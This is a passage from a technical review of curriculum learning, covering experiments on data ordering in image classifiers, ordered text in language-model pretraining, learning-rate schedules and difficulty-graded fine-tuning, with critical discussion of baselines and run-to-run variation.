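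Hacohen and Weinshall found the same pattern on the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets and on seven classes of cat from ImageNet. The advantage was larger on harder tasks, perhaps because a random batch from an easy task already contains enough easy examples. It was smaller for VGG, a standard architecture that they trained only three times per condition. Most of the benefit seemed to come from the beginning of training. A schedule that switched once, from a small pool of easy examples to the whole dataset, did about as well as a gradual one.

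They also analysed what a curriculum does to the goal of training. Suppose each possible setting of the network's weights receives a score U, the average of e^(−loss) over all the examples, so that a better fit gives a higher score. Drawing some examples more often than others changes the score, apart from a scaling factor, to

U + covariance(e^(−loss), probability of drawing the example)

The covariance is high for weights that do well on the examples the curriculum favours. If the best weights for the whole dataset also have the highest covariance, they remain the best under the curriculum, and their lead over any other weights stays the same or grows. The curriculum can then make a good solution easier to reach, but any gain in final accuracy would have to come from helping networks that would otherwise get stuck at a worse one.

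### The random-order control on a large scale

Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 models to find out how reliable such gains were. Their main experiments used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured an image's difficulty with a consistency score, which is the proportion of networks that classify the image correctly after training on random subsets of the data that exclude it. A higher score means an easier image.

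Wu and colleagues tested 180 pacing functions, combining six curve shapes, five starting sizes (from 0.25% to 80% of the data) and six growth periods. They ran each function with the easiest images first, with the hardest first and in random order, using three random starts for each ordering. Each run lasted 35,200 steps.

The random order is the most important control, because it keeps the growing pool but does not sort it by difficulty. Suppose an easy-first schedule beats shuffled training by half a percentage point. If the random order also gains half a point with the same pacing function, the whole gain comes from the changing size of the dataset rather than the sorting.

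Trying 180 schedules also gives one of them a good chance of looking better by luck. Suppose accuracy varies between repeated runs of the same schedule with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The average of three runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, and the best of 180 such averages will typically be almost half a point above the true value, even if every schedule is equally good. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues trained 540 networks on shuffled data, divided them into 180 groups of three and used the best group as a baseline.

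Many schedules beat the average shuffled network, but no schedule in any order was significantly better than the stricter baseline. The order made no visible difference. A random order produced the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the best single run on CIFAR-100. Removing images during training instead of adding them did not help either. Wu and colleagues got the same null result after 100 epochs' worth of steps on Food-101, which has 75,000 training photographs of food, all larger than the CIFAR images.

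"When Do Curricula Work?" attributes any marginal benefit entirely to the changing size of the dataset. The result resembles the convex case, where enough later training on all the data removes the effect of the earlier order, although ResNet-50's loss surface is not convex.

It is not entirely clear why Hacohen and Weinshall found gains where Wu and colleagues did not. Luck in choosing schedules is probably not the whole explanation, because for VGG on CIFAR-10, Hacohen and Weinshall also repeated the shuffled run as many times as they had tried schedules and kept the best result. Network size may matter more, since their clearest gains came from a moderate-sized network with only 2,500 training images, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that the benefit of curricula shrinks in larger networks. *CurBench*, a benchmark for curriculum methods, points out that the results of earlier studies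 are hard to compare directly because the studies used different datasets, networks and settings.

### Short runs and wrong labels

Wu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR experiments with 17,600, 1,760 and 352 steps, equivalent to 50, five and one epochs, to imitate the training of large text models, which rarely repeats the same data many times. Curricula were still no better than shuffling at 17,600 steps, but they helped at 1,760 and helped more at 352. Anti-curricula did not help at either of the shorter lengths. Easy-first order also gave the best results on Food-101 after five epochs' worth of steps.

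For these networks, a curriculum mostly sped up learning, and shuffled training caught up when it had enough time. At 352 steps, the random order also beat shuffling, so easy images did not account for all of the gain in the shortest runs. Many of the best schedules for short runs kept the pool small for much of training, so the networks trained repeatedly on part of the dataset, while a shuffled network had time to use each image only about once.

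Curricula also helped when the labels were unreliable. Wu and colleagues scrambled the labels of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the CIFAR-100 training images and recalculated the difficulty scores. Easy-first order beat shuffling, random order and anti-curricula by a large margin at every noise level. It also performed best on Food-101N, a set of 310,000 food photographs whose labels contain real mistakes, although Wu and colleagues used only one random start there.

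The scoring function helps explain this. If a picture of a bicycle is labelled "orchid", a network that has not trained on it will probably answer "bicycle", which counts as a mistake. Wrongly labelled images therefore tend to receive high difficulty scores and appear late in an easy-first schedule.

At 20% and 60% noise, the best schedules in effect ignored the noisy images for the whole of training. This changed which images the model trained on, and a developer could make the same change by deleting the noisy images and shuffling the rest. At 40% noise, none of the starting sizes matched the share of clean images, so no schedule could separate clean images from noisy ones as neatly. Easy-first order still did best, but that gain could also have come from filtering out some of the wrong labels.

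### A different route to the same accuracy

The schedules may still have affected training despite the null result. Wu and colleagues also studied the implicit curriculum, ranking the images by the epoch from which a network always classified them correctly.

When the training data was shuffled, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, learned the images in similar orders. Their orders were less similar to those of fully connected networks. The order also closely matched other measures of difficulty, such as the loss part-way through training and the consistency score. Difficulty is therefore partly a property of the images themselves, at least for networks of similar design.

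Wu and colleagues then tested whether a schedule could change this order. They trained the network on only a fifth of the images for the first 80% of training, then on all of them. When that fifth was the easiest or a random selection, the network still learned images in roughly the usual order. When it was the hardest fifth, the network learned harder images sooner, and its learning order correlated much less with the usual one.

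In the main comparison, anti-curricula, which present hard examples first, changed the course of training but finished with about the same accuracy as the other orders. Measured by accuracy, path dependence in these networks was low.

However, two networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Suppose each misclassifies 1,000 of 10,000 test images. They could misclassify the same 1,000 images, but if their mistakes were independent, they would share only about 100, and on about 1,800 images one network would be right and the other wrong. Comparing their answers image by image would show how much they disagree, with the disagreement between two networks trained on shuffled data as the baseline.

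The networks could also have learned different rules, as in Elman's example of the six patterns. One network might recognise ships by their shape and another by the water around them, and the two would give different answers only on photographs of ships in dry dock.

Besides accuracy, Hacohen and Weinshall also examined gradients. Using a network already trained on shuffled data, they calculated the average gradient for the easiest tenth of the small-mammal images. The result was similar whichever of three teacher networks was used to pick the easy images, but it was far from the average gradient of a random tenth or of the whole dataset. They took this as a sign that a curriculum steers the weights towards a different minimum. But the measurement shows only that easy images initially push the weights in a different direction, and later training on the full dataset could bring them back.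 Researchers would have to compare the finished networks to show that the final models differ.

### Later experiments

*Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026) gives the null result some more support. The experiment divided the training images into five groups by difficulty and varied only the order of the groups over 100 epochs. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, showed little variation between orders and no clear gain from easy-to-hard ordering. VGG-16 did best with an order that only partly followed difficulty. That may be a real difference between the architectures, but one of several orders can also score best by chance, as Wu and colleagues designed their baseline to show.

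Wu and colleagues tested only schedules that sort whole images from a fixed dataset. A trainer can also make every image easier at first and restore its detail later. In *EfficientTrain* (2023), networks start with only the low-frequency content of each picture, meaning its broad shapes without the fine texture, and with weaker augmentation (random alterations to the training images). This cut training time on ImageNet by a factor of more than 1.5 for many popular architectures without reducing accuracy, so the reported benefit is again speed. The coarse pictures also take less computation to process, so the shorter training time is not evidence that easy-first order alone makes each training step more useful.

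Order can have a more direct effect when a system's earlier outputs become part of its later inputs. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of research on marking out regions in images, describes an experiment by Torpey and colleagues in which each completed image became context for the ones that followed. Changing the order altered both the accuracy of the outlines and the number of simulated corrections they needed. But choosing images by the system's uncertainty did not consistently beat a random order. It did better with the best starting image, which the experimenters could identify only after seeing the results.

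## Language-model pretraining runs with ordered text

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a language model, when it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Order is more likely to matter here than in image classification, where networks trained on shuffled data caught up with those trained on ordered data, given enough training. Unlike an image classifier, a language model usually trains on each passage only once, so it has to retain what it learns from an early passage through all later training.

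The learning rate falls during most pretraining runs, so sorting the text affects both how strongly the model learns from each kind of text and how much of that learning can be overwritten later.

However, common grammar and well-known facts appear in millions of documents, and no simple sorting rule moves them all to one end of the run. Ordering can only change the timing of material that the rule concentrates in one place.

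### Measuring the difficulty of text

Web pages don't come with difficulty labels, so researchers estimate difficulty with measures that a program can compute. Each is based on a different property of the text, and most can wrongly score odd text as hard or easy.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens | A long list may be easy to predict |
| Lexical diversity | How varied the vocabulary is | Keyword lists can look advanced |
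| Readability | Length of sentences and words | It ignores what the text means |
| Compression ratio | How repetitive the text is | Repetition may come from templates |
| Fertility | Tokens per word | Unusual spellings raise it |
| Perplexity | How badly another language model predicts the text | Garbled text looks hard |
| Age of acquisition | The age at which people learn the words | Code can look easy |
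| Influence | How closely a text's gradient matches the average gradient | It favours sources with many documents |

A perplexity of 20 means that the other model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Text that is easy for a person may be hard for a model. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Mohamed Elgaar and Hadi Amiri sorted text by word frequency, starting with the rarest words. Much of the rare-word text was code and structured data, which models predict well. Text with more common words tended to have a higher loss, with a correlation of 0.73, so starting with common words, as a teacher might, would have put the text with the highest loss first.

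### The order that emerges without a curriculum

Language models have an implicit curriculum, as image classifiers do. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 small tasks through the pretraining of open models with between 410 million and 13 billion weights. Fifty-three of the tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running". The other 38 chained simple tasks together, as in turning "run" into "RUNNING". Liu and colleagues tested about 20 saved copies of each model from its first trillion tokens of training and recorded when its accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold.

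The models learned the tasks in similar orders. They learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and finally harder or chained tasks. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement across 45 pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Two models from one developer, one trained mostly on ordinary language and the other on a mixture with much more code, scored 0.87. The implicit curriculum therefore doesn't depend much on the exact data mixture.

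The agreement depends on how Liu and colleagues defined learning. When they instead recorded when a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, agreement fell substantially. By that definition, a weak model whose accuracy peaks at 10% is halfway at 5%, although it can barely do the task. They also placed all the tasks a model never learned together at the end of its order, so some of the agreement may come from tasks too hard for both models.

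The evidence that models learn the parts of a skill before the whole is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the chained task appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three before both. The checkpoints were roughly 20 billion tokens apart, so tasks that appeared at the same checkpoint may have emerged in either order.

None of these models were trained on text sorted by difficulty, so the results don't show whether a curriculum could change the order in which skills appear. They do suggest that an easy-first schedule often matches the order in which a model would learn anyway.

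In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people. The models first learned general patterns, such as which answers are common, and then stopped improving for a while before they could recall facts about particular people. During this plateau, they formed the internal circuits that they later used for recall. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, but the models then got less practice on the rare people. Starting with a limited group of people and then broadening to everyone can shorten the plateau without this drawback.

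The first group's facts help because frequent repetition lets the model develop a method of recall that it can then apply to other people; the facts themselves are no easier than the rest. A curriculum sorted by vocabulary or length could have a similar effect if it happened to bring repetitive material together near the start.

### Easy text first

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Yang Zhang and colleagues trained models with 0.5 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of English web text. They trained a model on the text in strictly sorted order for each of six of the measures above: length, lexical diversity, readability, compression ratio, fertility and perplexity. They then compared each model's average score on eight benchmarks with that of a model trained on the same text in random order.

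Five of the six models trained on ordered text were ahead of the shuffled model for about the first 4 billion tokens. The sixth, trained on text sorted by readability, started behind and gradually caught up. By the end, most of the ordered models scored about the same as the shuffled model or slightly higher. Sorting by lexical diversity gave a best score 1.8% above the shuffled model's, in 17.9% fewer steps. Sorting by length gave about the same best score as shuffling, in 27.5% fewer steps. The model trained on text sorted by perplexity started well but got worse late in training, probably because the text with the highest perplexity was often noise.

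Zhang and colleagues then tried gentler schedules. They split a larger pool of text into ten difficulty groups and drew samples at random within each group, moving from easy groups to hard ones. With equal time on each group, the compression-ratio curriculum matched the shuffled model's best score in 39.5% fewer steps, and the lexical-diversity curriculum did so in 31.7% fewer. The paper's headline range is 18% to 45%, but the top of that range comes from runs that reached only 99.5% of the shuffled model's best score.

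Another schedule ran through all ten groups every billion tokens, making ten short easy-to-hard cycles. Sorting by compression ratio worked better under this schedule than under any other, with a best score 2.2% above that of the model trained on shuffled text. Sorting by this measure could therefore help without a long opening of easy text. In this experiment, only sorting by compression ratio or length helped consistently, and the model trained on text sorted by lexical diversity did worse during training than the one trained on shuffled text.

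All these runs used a fixed learning rate, which makes the savings hard to apply to ordinary practice. Lowering the learning rate usually improves a shuffled model considerably near the end of training. Zhang and colleagues' shuffled models didn't get that improvement, so the ordered models had a weaker baseline to beat.

Their most interesting result came from using a curriculum as a warm-up. After the first 10 billion tokens, they trained both the ordered and the shuffled models on the same 10 billion new tokens in random order. The model that had completed the lexical-diversity curriculum finished 2.6% ahead of the one trained on shuffled text throughout. A run that started the second stage from the curriculum's best checkpoint finished 3.5% ahead, but it had skipped some of the text. In an experiment with 100 billion tokens, the lead was about 3.1%.

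The 2.6% gain is better evidence of a lasting effect than the early leads, because both models trained on the same text and ended with the same shuffled stage. But the shuffled model had largely stopped improving, which is surprising for a model of this size after so little text. The fixed learning rate may have caused this plateau, and decaying the rate as usual might have let the shuffled model catch up.

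### Three hundred billion tokens

Elgaar and Amiri trained for much longer. They trained Pythia models of each size from 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens in four orders: shuffled, or sorted by age of acquisition, word frequency or verb variety. At 1 billion weights, they compared only shuffled order and verb variety. Every run of a given length used the same passages, each 2,048 tokens long.

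To see whether a curriculum changed the course of training, they summarised each checkpoint with 14 statistics about the model's weights. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that divides a sequence into a small number of hidden states, to the runs of the smallest models, which have 14 million weights. The runs went through the same five phases in the same sequence under all four orders. Those with the frequency curriculum spent longer in one phase, while those with the other two curricula spent longer in the next. The analysis gives no sign that ordering fundamentally changed the course of training, though it covers only the smallest models, and five broad phases could hide many smaller differences.

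Ordering had a clearer effect on stability. Elgaar and Amiri measured the gradient noise scale, which is the variance of the gradient between examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. When it is high, the gradients from different examples point in conflicting directions. In models of 14 million to 70 million weights, the noise scale was often higher with shuffled text than with ordered text, especially late in training.

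Small models also have a bottleneck in their last layer, which turns a short list of numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Late in training, this layer can come to rely on only a few directions in its weights. In models of up to 160 million weights, this reliance rose sharply with shuffled text as the loss started to get worse, but not with any of the three curricula. The difference between the orders was almost gone at 410 million weights and was also small at 1 billion.

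The curricula had mixed effects on a test of English grammar. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question with a missing object by about 9 percentage points on average, though not for models with 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points. Elgaar and Amiri suggest that the model may have seen too little ordinary language early on to learn these patterns well, because the frequency curriculum starts with a lot of code.

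They also trained a small model on the verb-variety order in reverse. It lost much of the accuracy advantage of the original order, so direction mattered. But its last layer was still far less concentrated than the shuffled model's. Some of the gain in stability may therefore come from sorting the text in either direction.

### When either direction works

Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) found a stronger case of this in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*. They trained for roughly ten passes over about 10 million words of text, including speech addressed to children, dialogue and simple encyclopedia articles. They first trained a model on shuffled text, then used its checkpoints to calculate each document's influence.

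The score compares the direction of a document's gradient with that of the average gradient over the dataset. Suppose a model has two weights and the average gradient is (1, 0). If a document's gradient is (3, 4), the gradient has length 5, so the document scores 3/5, or 0.6. A document with the gradient (0, 2) scores 0, because training on it would not improve the model on the average document. Documents therefore score higher the more typical they are.

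Schoenegger and colleagues trained 84 models across two architectures, three versions of the dataset and 14 schedules. On the standard dataset, showing the least influential documents first in each pass raised the average score of a model that fills in missing words from 46.6% with shuffled text to 55.3%. The score of a model that predicts the next word rose only from 54.1% to 55.4%. Part of the difference is that the first model scored much lower with shuffled text, so it had more room to improve.

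Neither direction was consistently better across the experiments. If both low-to-high and high-to-low influence beat shuffling, the gain can't come from putting easy documents first. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that sorting helps by placing similar documents in the same batch. Researchers could test this by keeping each sorted batch intact and shuffling the order of the batches. Each combination had only one model, so the results don't show how much scores vary between runs.

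The schedule for revisiting the data also mattered. In some curricula, the model worked through the difficulty levels over the ten epochs without returning to earlier ones. For next-word models, the influence-based versions of this schedule scored 3 to 5 points lower than shuffled training. Going through the whole dataset in every epoch worked better in these experiments, although moving gradually from one level to the next is closer to how people are taught.

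Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of pretraining data ordering*, had a much better baseline for variation between runs, with 30 models of each architecture trained on shuffled data. They trained small models with 65 million weights on 10 million sentences from Italian Wikipedia for three epochs. They sorted the sentences by length and by two readability measures, in both directions, with three random starts for each.

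For models that predict the next word, easy-first order made little difference to which sentences were hard. Dini and colleagues ranked test sentences by perplexity, and the rankings from models trained on easy text first correlated above 0.93 with those from models trained on shuffled text. Hard-first order changed the rankings more, especially with text sorted by length or by the simpler readability measure. Both orders had a larger effect on models that fill in missing words.

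They also tested what linguistic information the models contained by training simple predictors to read 60 properties of a sentence from the models' internal activity. Ordering didn't improve the results overall, but some gains remained in the final models, mostly in properties related to the sorting rule. For example, models trained on text sorted by a measure that includes word length represented word length more clearly.

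Some apparent gains in speed came from how Dini and colleagues measured training. By the tenth checkpoint, the fill-in model that started with long sentences had processed 60 million tokens, while the one that started with short sentences had processed fewer than 9 million. Some of the early advantage of starting with long sentences disappeared when they compared models after equal numbers of tokens. Sorting by length did cut the average run for fill-in models from 7 hours 20 minutes to 5 hours 18 minutes. Sentences of similar length need less padding when they share a batch, so the saving was the same whether short or long sentences came first.

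Ordering also changed the models' internal representations. Dini and colleagues measured how evenly the representations of different sentences spread across directions. In fill-in models, sorting by length or by the simpler readability measure left them concentrated in fewer directions than shuffling did. In next-word models, the final differences were smaller, but the spread changed abruptly whenever a new epoch began and the sentences jumped from one end of the ordering to the other. A more flexible estimate of how many dimensions the representations occupy hardly changed, so ordering did not clearly make them simpler or more unified.

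### Saving the best text for last

Many developers use a simple kind of ordering. They train a model mostly on web text, then switch to a smaller collection of higher-quality text, often with more mathematics and code, in a final stage called mid-training or annealing. They usually choose this text for its quality or subject rather than its difficulty. The switch tends to happen as the learning rate approaches its lowest point, which can reduce the benefit of the better text.

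The reason is visible in the update rule used by AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models. At each step, AdamW shrinks all the weights slightly and then adds a new update. The shrinkage, α, equals the learning rate multiplied by the strength of weight decay. The final weights are therefore a weighted average of all the updates, in which the update from step i has the share

cᵢ = αᵢ × (1 − αᵢ₊₁) × (1 − αᵢ₊₂) × … × (1 − α_T)

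where T is the last step. A high learning rate increases an update's own share but reduces the share of everything before it. The table shows a run of only five steps, with α either constant at 0.3 or falling from 0.5 to 0.1. The remaining share belongs to the starting weights.

| Step | Share with constant α | Share with falling α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 15% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 15% | 22% |
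| 4 | 21% | 18% |
| 5 | 30% | 10% |

When the learning rate falls during training instead of staying constant, the updates in the middle of the run count most, rather than the last one. Real training has many more steps, and early updates also lose some of their value as the rest of the network changes, which moves the best position for data later in the run.

Shane Bergsma, Nolan Dey and Joel Hestness tested different positions directly in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. They trained ten models of 610 million weights, each on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a mixture rich in code. The code-rich text filled a different tenth of the run for each model. The researchers also trained a model on evenly mixed data and measured the finished model's loss on each batch it had trained on. The model had best retained the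 part of training where this loss was lowest.

Under all three learning-rate schedules tested, the code-rich text worked best when placed where this curve was lowest. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. The best place for the code was before the drop, even though the loss on new text kept falling afterwards. A developer watching only that loss might have saved the code for the end and got a worse result.

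Bergsma, Dey and Hestness use the same reasoning to explain a puzzling result from Llama 3, Meta's family of open models. Ending training on mathematics problems greatly improved the 8-billion-weight model's performance on a related test but did not help the 405-billion-weight model. The larger model's final stage lasted only 40 million tokens, or about three training steps, with a learning rate close to zero, so the model could hardly have learned anything from the problems, whatever their quality.

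Luo and colleagues separated the effects of data order and learning-rate decay by varying both. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from lowest to highest quality. Besides two standard decay schedules, they tried a constant rate combined with averaging the weights of the last six checkpoints. Averaging smooths out noise, as a low learning rate does, without making the last updates smaller. The table gives the average scores on eight benchmarks.

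| Learning rate | Shuffled | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual decay throughout | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then decay | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaged weights | 49.94 | 50.95 |

With averaged weights, the ordered model beat the shuffled one by about a point. But the fairest comparison is between the best ordered model and the best shuffled one, since a developer can choose the schedule that suits each. That gap is only 0.39 points, which may be within normal variation between runs.

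The gain was larger when high-quality text was scarcer. In a separate test that imitated mid-training, a run with ordered data and averaged weights scored 1.2 points above a standard shuffled run. Luo and colleagues also found that ordered data worked best when the learning rate fell to about a third of its peak instead of almost to zero. Combining this milder decay with weight averaging improved the average score by 1.64% over standard training.

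*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* gives more precise advice on when to start the decay. In the main experiments, a model with 630 million weights trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing of the decay, the loss on mathematics was lowest when the learning rate was still at its peak when the mathematics arrived and decayed only over the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained it. A constant rate and a decay that began as soon as the mathematics did both gave a higher loss. But concentrating the mathematics at the end raised the loss on web text, so the best schedule depends on what the model is for.

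A smaller test in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) fits this pattern. Its developers increased the share of curated text in the last 10% of training. This gave the best score of the four runs when the learning rate had stayed constant until that point, but when the rate had been falling throughout, the score was slightly lower than with the mixture left unchanged. The developers suspect that the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture.

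Learning-rate decay may also be less useful if more training follows. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that, at sizes of 1 billion and 8 billion weights, models pretrained without decay performed better after fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from example answers.

### Recency or difficulty?

An easy-to-hard curriculum could improve a model's score on hard text because starting with easy text helps the model learn hard text, or simply because the model has just trained on text like the test. If recency is the cause, the reverse order should give a better score on easy text, and both advantages should fade after enough further training on a shuffled mixture.

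Recency explains much of the benefit of saving high-quality text for last. Luo and colleagues measured validation loss on high-quality text, so training from worst to best ended on text like the validation set. When they reversed the order under a constant learning rate, the loss tended to rise as training moved towards low-quality text. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness placed the same code-rich text at different points in training, so the best position depended only on timing.

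Dini and colleagues' models showed the effect repeatedly within a single run. The predictors that predicted linguistic properties from the models' activity were generally more accurate after the models had trained on complex sentences than after they had trained on simple ones. In most of the hard-first runs, the predictors' accuracy fell towards the end of each epoch and recovered at the start of the next. A measurement at the end of a sorted epoch therefore partly reflects the sentences the model saw last.

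Reversing the verb-variety order changed accuracy, but this does not settle the question either, because the two orders also ended with different text. Zhang and colleagues' warm-up experiment is harder to explain by recency, because the ordered and shuffled models both finished training on the same 10 billion shuffled tokens. A hard-first warm-up followed by the same shuffled text would be a useful control. If it gave the same 2.6% gain, starting with easy text would not be the reason for the gain.

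## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on problems of graded difficulty

After pretraining, developers train language models on much smaller sets of tasks, using either example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or scores for the model's own answers (reinforcement learning). Both methods often use mathematics problems, puzzles and programming tasks. The difficulty of these tasks is easier to measure than that of web text, because a program can count the steps in a solution or check how often a model gets the answer right.

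Order could matter more in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning, where the model has a worked solution to learn from however hard the problem is. In reinforcement learning, the model may learn nothing from a problem it always fails, so it may need easier problems to start learning at all.

### Five kinds of difficulty

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights on 20,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They sorted the problems by ten measures from five families.

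| Family | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Problem difficulty | Reasoning steps, complexity of the symbols, how hard the question is to understand, or the model's success rate |
| Model surprisal | How improbable the model finds its own answer |
| Confidence margin | How far the model prefers its first choice of token to its second |
| Predictive uncertainty | How widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens |
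| Decision variability | How inconsistently the model solves the problem over repeated attempts |

For each measure, one run went from low values to high ("forward") and another from high to low ("reverse"). Forward order isn't always easy-first. Forward order by confidence margin, for example, starts with the problems the model is least sure about, so it is closer to an anti-curriculum.

No measure or direction was best throughout. Jia and colleagues also argue that sorting by surprisal, confidence or uncertainty mainly changes how fast the loss falls, while sorting by success rate or variability changes its final value.

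Their training-loss curves cover only 100 steps, so they are weak evidence for this claim about the end result of training. With their batch size, three epochs would take about 470 steps even on all eight of their processors. Training loss also depends on the current batch, so at any given step the curves for different orders show the loss on different problems.

Final accuracy is a better test, because if sorting by uncertainty changes only the speed of learning, both directions should end at about the same accuracy. Jia and colleagues sorted the problems either one by one or into three broad groups, with the problems shuffled inside each group. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model trained on shuffled problems scored 62.5%.

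| Measure | One by one, low to high | One by one, high to low | Groups, low to high | Groups, high to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty per token | 70.1% | 56.8% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Success rate | 60.2% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 69.7% |
| Variability | 63.3% | 61.0% | 58.0% | 65.2% |

When the problems were sorted one by one, the sorting direction mattered most for uncertainty, which contradicts the claim. The claim is supported when they were sorted into three groups, where direction mattered most for success rate and variability. But the better direction for variability was different in the two versions, so the differences may not be reliable.

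Chance could account for many of these differences. Each test had 512 problems, and Jia and colleagues report one run per order. Two equally good models that each solve about 62% of problems would differ by 6 points or more about one time in twenty, even without variation between training runs. The main experiments alone included 300 comparisons with a shuffled model.

Each model's results are also all compared with the same shuffled run. For Mistral, the 7-billion-weight model, 18 of the 20 orders beat that run on a set of simple word problems, and none beat it on competition problems. Sorting in either direction might help with simple word problems but not competition problems, but the same pattern would appear if the shuffled run happened to do badly on the first test and well on the second.

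Jia and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run, so the models they compared may have had different amounts of training. Repeating the shuffled runs, as Wu and colleagues did for image classifiers, would show which gains are larger than the usual variation between runs.

### When hard problems also teach easy ones

*Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (Ding and Ye, 2026) proposes an explanation for why curricula help on some tasks and not others. Ding and Ye fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on Sudoku puzzles, artificial school-mathematics problems (iGSM), and programming tasks (KodCode). They divided each dataset into four or five difficulty levels, based on the number of blank cells for Sudoku, the number of reasoning steps for iGSM, and how often a GPT model passed the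 task's tests for KodCode.

The curriculum went through the levels from easiest to hardest. A mixed schedule did the same but drew half of each stage's examples at random from all levels. The third schedule was ordinary shuffling. All three had the same training budget.

| Task | Curriculum | Mixed | Shuffled | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0.205 | 0.190 | 0.164 | 1,000 |
| iGSM | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.353 | 200 |
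| KodCode | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.607 | 200 |

Each schedule performed best on one task. Ding and Ye explain this by how much training at one difficulty level improves performance at another, which they work out from a single gradient descent step.

Suppose the model trains on level j, where the gradient of the loss is gⱼ. With learning rate η, the weights change from w to w − ηgⱼ. For a small step, the change in the loss on another level, i, is approximately the gradient on that level multiplied by the change in the weights:

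Lᵢ(w − ηgⱼ) − Lᵢ(w) ≈ −η gᵢ·gⱼ

The dot product gᵢ·gⱼ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, in which case training on level j also lowers the loss on level i. A step on level i itself would lower that loss by about η gᵢ·gᵢ. Dividing one reduction by the other gives what Ding and Ye call relative transfer:

Re(i, j) = (gᵢ·gⱼ) / (gᵢ·gᵢ)

For example, a model with two weights might have a gradient of (2, 0) on easy problems and (1, 3) on hard ones. The dot product of the two gradients is 2, and the easy gradient's dot product with itself is 4, so transfer from hard to easy is 2/4, or 0.5. A step on hard problems would improve the model on easy ones half as much as a step on easy problems would. Transfer from easy to hard is 2/10, or 0.2. If the hard gradient were (−1, 3), transfer from hard to easy would be −0.5, and training on hard problems would make the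 model worse at easy ones.

A pure curriculum ends by training on only the hardest problems, so its final score depends partly on whether those problems also exercise the easier skills. In Sudoku, transfer from the hardest puzzles to the easier ones was consistently strong, and the curriculum did best. Transfer was much weaker for iGSM and KodCode, where schedules that kept returning to easier problems did best. Transfer from hard problems to easier ones therefore predicts how much the model will forget in the last stage of a curriculum.

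It doesn't show that starting with easy puzzles helped the model learn the hard ones. If training on hard Sudoku puzzles improves performance on easy ones so much, training on hard puzzles throughout might work as well as the curriculum. The ratio also comes from a first-order approximation, which becomes less accurate over many steps.

The differences the theory has to explain are also uncertain. The curriculum's lead over shuffling on Sudoku is 41 puzzles out of 1,000, slightly more than chance would usually produce. The best and worst schedules differ by about eight problems out of 200 on iGSM and five on KodCode, which could easily be noise.

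Ding and Ye then built a schedule that uses the ratio during training. Every 25 steps, it estimates transfer from eight examples per level, then increases training on easier levels that benefit little from training on the current one. Training with this schedule gave scores of 0.231 on Sudoku, 0.428 on iGSM and 0.619 on KodCode, better than any of the fixed schedules. A Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 0.875 on iGSM with this schedule, compared with 0.673 with the best fixed one. The schedule changes how often the model trains on each level as well as when, so shuffling the same examples in the same proportions would be a useful control.

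### Problems just beyond a model's ability

Another way to measure difficulty is to compare models of different strengths. In *Level Up*, Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026) rank models from weakest to strongest. They call a problem transitional at a given level if every model below that level fails it and every model at or above that level solves it. If the third of five models solves a problem but the fourth fails it, the problem doesn't count as transitional, because the third model may have been lucky.

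In mathematics, they built series from models of different sizes, from checkpoints of one model during training, and from one model with different numbers of worked examples in its prompt. They then trained small models on GSM8K's transitional problems in easy-first, random or hard-first order. Easy-first order gave the highest accuracy for all three kinds of series.

They found the same ranking in chess with Maia-2, a model that imitates human players of different ratings. They trained its weakest setting to find the best moves in puzzles that marked the steps up to stronger settings. Easy-first order beat random order, which beat hard-first order. Easy-first order also did best when the model was trained on positions from ordinary games and tested on puzzles.

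Comparing easy-first with hard-first tests the effect of order well, because both schedules spend equal time on each level. Comparing them with random order isolates that effect slightly less well, because random sampling draws more often from levels with more problems. Ordinary sampling from the full dataset also changes which problems are included, because the transitional set leaves out those that every model solves or that none does.

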